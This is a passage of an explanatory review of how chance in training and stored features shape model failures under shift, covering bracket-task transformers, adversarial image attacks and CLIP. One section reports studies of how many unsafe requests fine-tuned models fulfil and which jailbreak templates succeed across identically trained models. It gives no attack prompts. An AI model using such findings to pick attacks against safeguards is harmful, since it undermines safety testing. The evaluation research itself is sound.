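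Two observations support this account. First, all 18 models had one layer and no weight decay, while every one-layer model with weight decay learned to count. Weight decay tends to remove weights that are no longer useful in training, so it should remove a leftover circuit. Second, many one-layer models that learned to count had earlier matched the shortcut's accuracy on new strings. However, the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training and did not locate the circuit, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a test on familiar data can't reveal such a circuit, however large the test is.

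### Forecasting the rule from attention

Even when two models give the same answers to every familiar string, we may be able to predict from their internal computation which rule each will follow on new ones. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in the attention weights, which determine how much information an attention head takes from each position. They examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer.

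The researchers called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point, $o(j)<c(j)$. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if it gave every violation more attention than every other position, or the reverse, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

Hierarchical heads on familiar strings were a good sign that a model would follow nesting on new ones. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the new strings. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so its absence was less informative.

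Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, had already given a reason to expect such misses. They proved that two-layer transformers can handle nested brackets with many different attention patterns, including one that gives every position equal weight. In their experiments, ordinary training also produced models with similar accuracy but very different attention patterns. Someone who looks for one recognisable pattern will therefore overlook models that follow the same rule in another way.

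Li and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on models they had not used to build it. They measured success by the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Information used | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a hierarchical head is present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
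| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone gave the best forecast when the researchers had already seen models with the same settings. They were almost useless for a new combination of depth and weight decay, but attention still helped.

Settings also can't distinguish two models that share them, so the more relevant evidence here comes from comparing models with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever deeper models with the same settings varied widely, those without a hierarchical head typically scored lower on new strings than at least three-quarters of those with one.

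### A sign that is not the cause

An attention pattern that predicts whether a model follows the nesting rule does not necessarily cause it to do so. Li and colleagues tested for causation with an ablation that forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. If a model's attention to violations implements the nesting rule, the model should follow the rule less often after the ablation.

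The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. In models with heads that always favoured violations, it reduced nesting, as expected. Sign-matching heads favoured violations if the last symbol was one, and the remaining positions otherwise. Models with these heads followed nesting *more* often after the ablation, so the heads had been suppressing the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced its attention with an average pattern instead of an even one.

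A difference in how heads were classified weakens the connection between this result and the forecasts. The forecasts used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, but the suppressing heads were those that matched signs on new strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. Heads classified on new strings forecast nesting about as well as those classified on familiar strings, so heads can still predict a rule that they work against. But a head identified in an ordinary test may function differently on new data.

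Ablation on familiar data also revealed little about which components matter on new data. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant in an ordinary test may therefore matter a great deal under distribution shift.

Li and colleagues conclude that interpretability can be used to forecast a model's behaviour without finding its cause. For example, an evaluator could use a sign-matching head to predict nesting, but a developer who tried to repair a model by strengthening that head might reduce nesting instead. In other tasks, however, Huang and colleagues found that causal features forecast errors better than non-causal ones.

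The researchers also analysed 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters (adjustable numbers), that turn statements into questions. These models differed essentially only in their random seeds. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

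Models with perfect scores on familiar sentences followed different rules on new ones. Having a head that attends to the main auxiliary only modestly predicted which rule a model would follow. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, so always guessing that rule would have been right almost as often. Ablating the heads had almost no effect.

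These experiments show that chance can lead near-identical models to learn different rules, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues removed every string from the training data that could distinguish a counting rule from a nesting rule, whereas ordinary data may contain some examples that favour the intended rule. The bracket models also had at most about 153,000 parameters, and the researchers expect random variation to matter less in larger models, though not to disappear.

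### Seeds in larger language models

Studies of pretraining partly support that expectation. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models then slowly converged again, the largest fastest, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones, so agreement on average text may hide disagreement about unusual inputs.

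Safety behaviour can vary more visibly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on a new dataset that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though random sampling of the answers may account for some of this gap. Fine-tuning made the models less safe with every seed, but by different amounts.

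Seed effects can also be much smaller than the effects of training data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of safety-training Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe answers and 8 points for refusals of harmless requests, while changing the safety data had much larger effects. But two seeds are too few to show the full range of chance variation, and all the runs started from the same pretrained model.

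#### The same safety training, different jailbreaks

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also repeated the pretraining. They took one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each dataset. They ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

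For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of answers that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts that work best on one model also work best on the other. With only 20 answers per prompt, even identical models would have a correlation below 1, so the researchers divided each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's results are across its own samples.

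Two models built on the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on which of these 25 datasets was used. All 150 models had the same safety data, so this doesn't mean that data matter little in general. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that even a change confined to the last part of pretraining can affect how much refusal a model loses in later training.

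The seed was a poor explanation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were identical. The runs differed only in hardware, software and tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations. Models from these separate runs had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run, all on the same dataset. By Hesslow's conditions, repeating the supposed cause should reproduce the failure, but repeating the seed mostly did not. To explain why one of these models fails, researchers would need to find out what it learned during its pretraining run.

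Chance in pretraining also affects which attack looks strongest. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who retrains a model and retests only the attacks that worked before could therefore miss the new model's worst weakness.

The pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the seed of the later training, though all three estimates are imprecise. Comparing two datasets using only one model trained on each still gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset.

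The automatic judge is a weakness of the study. It often mislabelled refusals as compliance, and correcting it with human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Because models from the same run give nearly identical answers, such errors could also make them look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, although the size of the difference was uncertain.

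Nobody knows whether the most capable models vary as much. Repeating pretraining takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each of ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. In their own experiment, a model's average failure rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by about 3.4 percentage points. If released models vary by similar amounts, chance differences between training runs could change the order of the closely ranked models in Cisco's test, but they could not explain the 80-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off.

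## Why small input changes fool some image classifiers more than others

Much of the theory of adversarial inputs concerns image classifiers. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, so an attacker can change it by amounts too small for people to notice, and researchers can calculate which changes reduce the classifier's accuracy most.

An adversarial example for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ is a slightly altered picture $x+\delta$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong:

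$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier may withstand changes limited under one norm but not the other, so anyone who claims it is robust should specify the norm and the budget.

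Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each one by a weight of size $w$ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the total by $150{,}528\,\epsilon w$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\epsilon w$, or $388\,\epsilon w$, so the attacker's changes are about 388 times as effective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, calls this accumulation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

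Any classifier that adds up many weak clues is somewhat vulnerable to small input changes. To explain why some are easier to fool than others, a theory must also account for which clues each classifier uses or how it represents them internally.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises an influential theory from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which holds that classifiers rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures but stop doing so after a small change. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. People don't notice it, but using it makes a classifier more accurate, so training favours it.

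The main evidence is an experiment in which researchers deliberately train a classifier on wrong labels. For example, they alter photographs of cats until one classifier labels them as dogs, then train a new classifier on the altered photographs with the label "dog". To a person, the labels are all wrong, yet a classifier trained this way on all the categories also learns to label ordinary pictures correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples must explain. The alterations apparently contain something that real photographs of dogs also contain.

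If the theory is right, classifiers trained on the same data should have similar weaknesses, because they learn the same fragile patterns. A classifier should also become more robust if those patterns no longer help it classify its training data. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite evidence against the second prediction in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. Ang Li and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on "robust features" were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Robust features are hard to extract, so some fragile patterns may have remained in the data, but the result suggests that the data aren't the whole explanation.

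#### Fine detail and broad shapes

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan argue in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness* that a classifier that relies on fine detail should be easier to fool. In any picture, low spatial frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high ones carry fine texture and sharp edges. The low frequencies are usually much stronger, so a small disturbance drowns out the fine detail first.

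To measure this reliance, the researchers divided the spectrum into eight bands. For each band, they estimated how much more information a classifier's output carries about the correct label when the picture includes that band. Two bands may carry the same information, so the researchers averaged this gain over different combinations of the other bands. They then combined the eight results into a score that is higher when a classifier relies more on low frequencies.

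Among eight image models, including two ResNets and a vision transformer, those with higher scores had smaller errors under attack. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) reports that the score also correlates with errors on pictures with common defects such as blur, and that 200 pictures are enough to calculate it. These correlations fit Hoak and colleagues' finding that more robust models tend to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict.

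Comparing these eight models can't show that frequency is the cause, because they differ in many other ways. In a better test, Luo and colleagues also trained models on pictures limited to low or high frequencies, and found that training on the stronger signals tended to make models more robust. However, they tested those models with random noise, which is much milder than an attack.

### Features that share dimensions

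How a network stores its features may also affect how easily small input changes fool it. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that attackers could exploit superposition, because it makes the directions of different features overlap.

Suppose a layer represents features as directions $v_1,\dots,v_M$ of length one. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, the activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. The network reads out feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

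$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature $j$. Most features are absent from ordinary pictures, so the interference is small. But an attacker can add small amounts of many features at once, in a combination that ordinary pictures never contain.

For example, suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker can change the strengths of all the features by a total of 0.5, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm. If nothing overlapped, the attacker could shift the readout by at most 0.50, by spending the whole budget on the feature itself. With the overlaps, the largest possible shift is

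$$0.5\times\sqrt{1+100\times 0.1^2}=0.5\times\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$$

The attacker changes the feature being read out by about 0.354 and each of the 100 other features by about 0.035. The first change adds 0.354 to the readout. The others add only about 0.0035 each, but together they add another 0.354.

The advantage depends heavily on the norm used to limit the attacker. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to 0.05, the readout shifts by 0.05 without overlap and by $0.05+100\times0.1\times0.05=0.55$ with overlap, which is 11 times as much.

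This theory predicts that a network is easier to fool when it packs more features into the same space, and that researchers can work out the best attack from how those features overlap.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the first prediction with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, few are active at once, and the network learns to store more than 20. The researchers could therefore control superposition by changing how often features were active, and they trained 30 models in which this ranged from always to 10% of the time. They attacked each model by looking for a small input change that made its reconstruction as bad as possible.

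Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but the way their features overlapped also mattered. Models that stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions were the one clear exception. The final step in these networks sets negative values to zero, so when one feature in a pair is active, it pushes the readout of the other below zero and the network discards the interference.

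Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs, which could affect robustness in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with more superposition look *more* robust, so superposition may reduce robustness by more than they measured.

The researchers also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors. Altered and clean inputs each contributed half of the training objective. The resulting models were more robust and had less superposition. In the models they examined closely, there was about half as much interference between features on average. Some models were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, perhaps because the remaining features overlapped in less harmful ways.

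In these small networks, changing either superposition or robustness affected the other. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness affected superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They compared versions of ResNet18 that were adversarially trained on attacks of different sizes.

They could not measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and measured the reconstruction error, which should rise with superposition. With the same number of features active at once, the autoencoders had lower error on the more robust versions.

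Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for this, but activations that vary in fewer directions could be easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less. The paper also lists layers up to 2,048 dimensions wide, which appears to be an error because ResNet18's last layer has 512. The evidence from the toy models is therefore much stronger than the evidence from ResNet18.

### Working out the attack from the overlaps

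*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the second prediction with a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Researchers can therefore calculate whether a change to the input altered the correct answer or only fooled the network.

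The network first compresses the input $x$ into a small number of dimensions, $h=W_e x$, then scores each class $c$ by how far $h$ extends along a direction $w_c$. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$ as efficiently as possible, the attacker should change it in the direction

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

The term $w_t-w_s$ is the direction that raises the target's score relative to the original class's. Multiplying this direction by $W_e^\top$ converts it into a change to the input.

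Two networks of the same size can have different weaknesses under this formula. Suppose both represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at $(1,0)$ and class 2 at $(0,1)$. An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves in the direction $(-1,1)$. If class 3 lies at $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$, it is perpendicular to the attack, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the evidence for it. If it lies instead at $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$, it points in the opposite direction to the attack, and removing evidence for class 3 helps make the input look like class 2.

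Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A close match was to be expected, because the search follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and in a linear network like this one the formula is essentially the gradient. With 90 classes, an attack that didn't use gradients matched less well, at 0.55.

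Giving the network as many dimensions as classes removed superposition. Each class had its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks fooled the network without changing the correct answer. In networks with only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

#### Why some attacks work on several models

Attacks designed for one classifier often fool another. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this happens when the two arrange their features similarly. They trained models with different random seeds on three kinds of data. When the features were independent, the models arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on a second model. When features occurred in pairs, 33% did. When a single pattern linked all the features, there were few ways to arrange them without interference, and 98% of attacks transferred.

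Image classifiers trained from scratch on the same pictures also developed similar overlaps with different seeds, probably because the same classes were hard to tell apart. Classifiers built from a model already trained on millions of pictures classified the new pictures almost perfectly, and the arrangement of their overlaps varied randomly between runs. Chance may therefore affect the weaknesses of some image models more than others, much as it determined which rule the bracket models learned.

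#### The test on real pictures

The researchers then trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They narrowed the layer before the final classification to between two and ten dimensions. Each attack aimed to change the classification from the original class to a target class. The researchers measured how it affected the other eight classes and compared this with what the overlaps predicted. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

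| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the form of the attack very well in the narrowest networks and poorly in the widest. Increasing weight decay produced the same pattern in networks without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

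Stevinson and colleagues note that as the layer narrowed, accuracy on pictures with defects such as blur and noise fell along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. They conclude that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity. But the same figures are also evidence against the idea that overlap in this layer explains how robust these classifiers are. The average overlap was five times as high in the narrowest networks as in the widest, yet accuracy under attack differed by only 2.3 percentage points. The narrowest networks also kept a slightly larger share of their ordinary accuracy under attack (20%, compared with 15% for the widest).

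Features may also overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. An attacker needs only one weakness, and the easiest to exploit in these classifiers seems to have been something other than overlap in the final layer.

### Dropping the fragile features

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not establish why. Elimadi, an independent researcher, connects their finding to the explanation based on features in the data. If adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, fewer features have to fit into the same space, so they overlap less.

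Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but decided in advance which features were robust. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. It dropped none at the two highest levels after ordinary training.

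The set-up makes this result very likely. At the highest level of sparsity, about three strong features were active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so a typical input had a length of almost 10. The attack budget was a tenth of that, or about 1, while an active weak feature had a value of about 0.19. The budget was therefore several times what an attacker needed to erase a weak feature or create a false one, so storing weak features would have helped the network little. In real pictures, fragile patterns may be more useful than these weak features and harder to distinguish from robust ones.

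The experiment shows that the data and superposition explanations can both be true of one network. It doesn't show that real classifiers respond to adversarial training this way, and Elimadi suggests testing them next with sparse autoencoders.

### Using too little of the difference between classes

According to the superposition account, networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they store too many features in too little space. Gao, Lu and colleagues at the University of Iowa instead attribute the vulnerability to what they call feature compression, in which networks base their decisions on too few features.

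The standard of comparison is an ideal classifier that assigns an input to the nearest known example. If two examples from different classes are a distance $L$ apart, an attacker has to move an input at least $L/2$ to change the ideal classifier's answer. A network may respond to a different direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the straight line between the examples. An attacker who moves the input in that direction needs, in the simplest case, only a fraction $|\cos\theta|$ of the distance. If the network's direction lies exactly along the line between the examples, $|\cos\theta|=1$ and the attacker has no advantage.

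In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with $|\cos\theta|$ typically around $1/\sqrt d$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Gao, Lu and colleagues prove that a similar factor can limit the robustness of linear networks that classify random data perfectly. The ideal classifier can withstand changes whose size grows with $\sqrt d$, while a change of roughly constant size fools the network, so the network's robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible.

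This is also a reason not to explain fragility only by the accumulation of small changes. Chosen changes are far more harmful than random ones to almost any classifier, including the ideal one. In the researchers' example, the ideal classifier can withstand random changes proportional in size to $d$ and chosen changes proportional to $\sqrt d$, while the network can withstand random changes proportional to $\sqrt d$ and chosen changes of constant size. Switching from random to chosen changes reduces the size each can withstand by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so this reduction can't explain why the network is less robust.

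The theory predicted robustness well for small networks trained on 12-dimensional random data. In 18 networks that classified their data perfectly and closely met the theory's assumptions, the predicted robustness was on average 0.328 of the ideal, compared with 0.365 when calculated from the trained weights.

The evidence from real photographs is much weaker. For four pictures of English springer spaniels, the researchers predicted how much change would make a large classifier label each one as an Afghan hound. Two predictions were within about 20% of the measured value, and the other two were too low by factors of about 1.6 and 2.4. The ideal is also doubtful here, because they based it on the distance between two photographs. Most of that distance may come from the background and the dog's pose, so an ideal classifier might need a much smaller change to label the dog as a different breed.

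The account explains why one network is more robust than another only if the more robust one relies on a better direction. Researchers could check this by comparing the angles in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same classifier.

Barsbey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that the kind of structure that makes a network easy to compress conflicts with robustness, even under adversarial training. This structure also contributed to universal adversarial examples, in which one change fools the network on many inputs. Stevinson and colleagues, who include Barsbey, argue that compression alone doesn't determine which attacks work, as the example with three classes in two dimensions shows.

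### Directions that real pictures never take

Almost every random list of pixel values looks like static. Pictures of recognisable things occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and researchers often model this part as a curved surface, or manifold. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the pictures vary, is much smaller than the number of pixels. Training teaches a classifier little about images off this surface, so a small change that moves an image off it may abruptly change the classifier's answer.

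*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that the step off the data surface needed to fool a classifier can become arbitrarily small, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as the gap between the data's intrinsic dimension and the number of pixels grows. But steps off the surface can't be the only problem, because in experiments for *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks designed to stay approximately on the surface succeeded more often than attacks that left it. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Stutz and colleagues (2019) regard adversarial examples on the surface as ordinary errors of generalisation. On that view, examples on and off the surface need different explanations.

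The distinction may also explain why adversarial training affects architectures differently. Image models usually become more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Encoder language models such as BERT, which analyse text, gain less robustness but lose little accuracy. Decoder models, which generate text, have become more robust when researchers applied adversarial training to several internal layers.

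*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) attributes these differences to which layers have low intrinsic dimension. In image models and decoders, the early layers do, so adversarial examples tend to leave the surface, and training on them improves robustness. In encoders, the later layers do, so adversarial examples tend to stay on the surface, and training on them mostly improves accuracy.

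The researchers used this account to choose where to apply adversarial training. They altered the activations in the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension instead of altering the input. For encoders, this increased robustness and cut computing time by 25–33%. This successful prediction is good evidence for the account, but it concerns broad types of model and doesn't explain why one image classifier is more robust than another of the same type.

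### Robust behaviour without new features

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer on 10,000 pictures with either blur or random noise, not on attacks as the title suggests. They found little change in how the network represented features. If robustness depends on those representations, training that makes a network more robust should change them.

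Fine-tuning the network on pictures with the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary ones. The correct class also became the network's top prediction at an earlier layer, and the way it spread its attention over blurred pictures changed somewhat.

Its features changed much less. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the features in each picture with those in its blurred version, and the similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. This suggests that the network learned to make better use of features it already had. But the researchers looked at only one late layer, and they compared individual patches of the picture. The classifier bases its answer on a separate summary of the whole picture, so they could have missed a change in that summary.

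The result is consistent with Gorton and Lewis's because blur, unlike an attacker's changes, isn't chosen to exploit the network's features. Training on blur can therefore succeed without changing those features, while adversarial training may have to change them.

Improvements on blur also didn't carry over to noise, or the reverse, although a simple version of the frequency account predicts that training on blur should help with both. Blur removes fine detail, so a network trained on blurred pictures should learn to rely on broad shapes, which noise obscures less. Either the fine-tuning was too brief to make the network ignore fine detail, or robustness to these defects depends on more than the frequencies the network uses.

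### Where the theories conflict

Several of the theories describe different stages of one process. The data determine which features are useful and which tend to occur together. A network with limited space then arranges those features so that the ones that often occur together interfere as little as possible. An attacker combines features that rarely occur together. Stevinson and colleagues point out that this usually means leaving the surface that real pictures occupy.

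In the account from data, the alterations in the experiment with wrong labels contain fragile patterns that really do predict the label. Gorton and Lewis's explanation, based on superposition, is that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, and the new classifier learns from those. Stevinson and colleagues' toy experiment with independent features favours superposition. Every feature was real evidence for its class, and all the models learned from the same kind of data, yet only 5% of attacks transferred between them. If shared data were enough to produce shared weaknesses, many more should have transferred.

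Researchers disagree more sharply over what to do with fragile features. Elimadi's experiment suggests that a robust network drops them. Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that an apparently fragile feature may be one part of a robust one, and that a robust classifier may need it. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their ears, so a small change to the ears fools it. The ears look like a fragile feature, but they are a good clue. The classifier fails because it doesn't use the rest of the dog.

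The paper's title calls feature compression "the root cause" of fragility. In a University of Iowa (2026) news release, Lu makes the more modest claim that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". The explanation still affects what developers should do. If fragile features are harmful in themselves, developers should remove them from the training data or train the network to ignore them. If they are parts of something more reliable, removing them would discard useful information, so developers should train the network to combine them with the rest of the picture.

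## Changing one ingredient of training

Researchers who control a model's training can change one part of it, keep the rest the same and see whether the model performs better or worse under stress. But training large models is expensive, so most of these experiments use small or old ones.

### Why CLIP recognised sketches

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model from 2021, on 400 million web pictures and their captions. Earlier classifiers learned from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, most of them photographs. On a new test set designed to resemble ImageNet's original one, these classifiers typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP was also much better at classifying sketches and paintings.

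More accurate models tend to do better on shifted data anyway, so researchers subtract what ordinary accuracy would predict. Let $\beta(a)$ be the accuracy on shifted data that is typical of ImageNet-trained models with ordinary accuracy $a$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the wording of the class names at test time, and the training objective.

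To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, the researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on the pictures with captions and others on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP. The researchers then trained a model on 15 million web pictures, using the captions only to find class labels for about a tenth of them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, while a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. So captions alone did not make a model robust, and a model that didn't learn directly from captions could be about as robust as one that did.

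The training objective and the wording of class names didn't explain the difference either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the pictures lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the remaining explanation was the kind of pictures. Fang and colleagues credited their diversity, but these experiments compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity on its own. The web pictures might also have helped simply because they included sketches.

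#### Robustness or overlap

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of this suspicion. From a training set of about 201 million pictures, they removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14%, so the retrained model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points.

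However, removing close matches to a test sketch of a dog leaves plenty of other sketches in the data. For a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They ran it on a filtered training set from the earlier study and found that at least 6.4% of the pictures were renditions. They then trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million pictures and tested them on cleaned collections of photographs and of renditions.

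| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The first and third rows make the cleanest comparison, because the random pictures also include many that the classifier couldn't classify. Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Collecting more photographs would probably not have had the same effect. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random web pictures. But models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

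If robustness means coping with data harder than the training data, much of CLIP's apparent robustness doesn't count, because CLIP had seen sketches in training and they were a smaller shift for it than for a model that hadn't. A user who only needs to classify sketches may not care why CLIP does well on them, but the reason matters for predicting failures. A model that does well on sketches because it has seen sketches may do badly on thermal images if its training data contained none.

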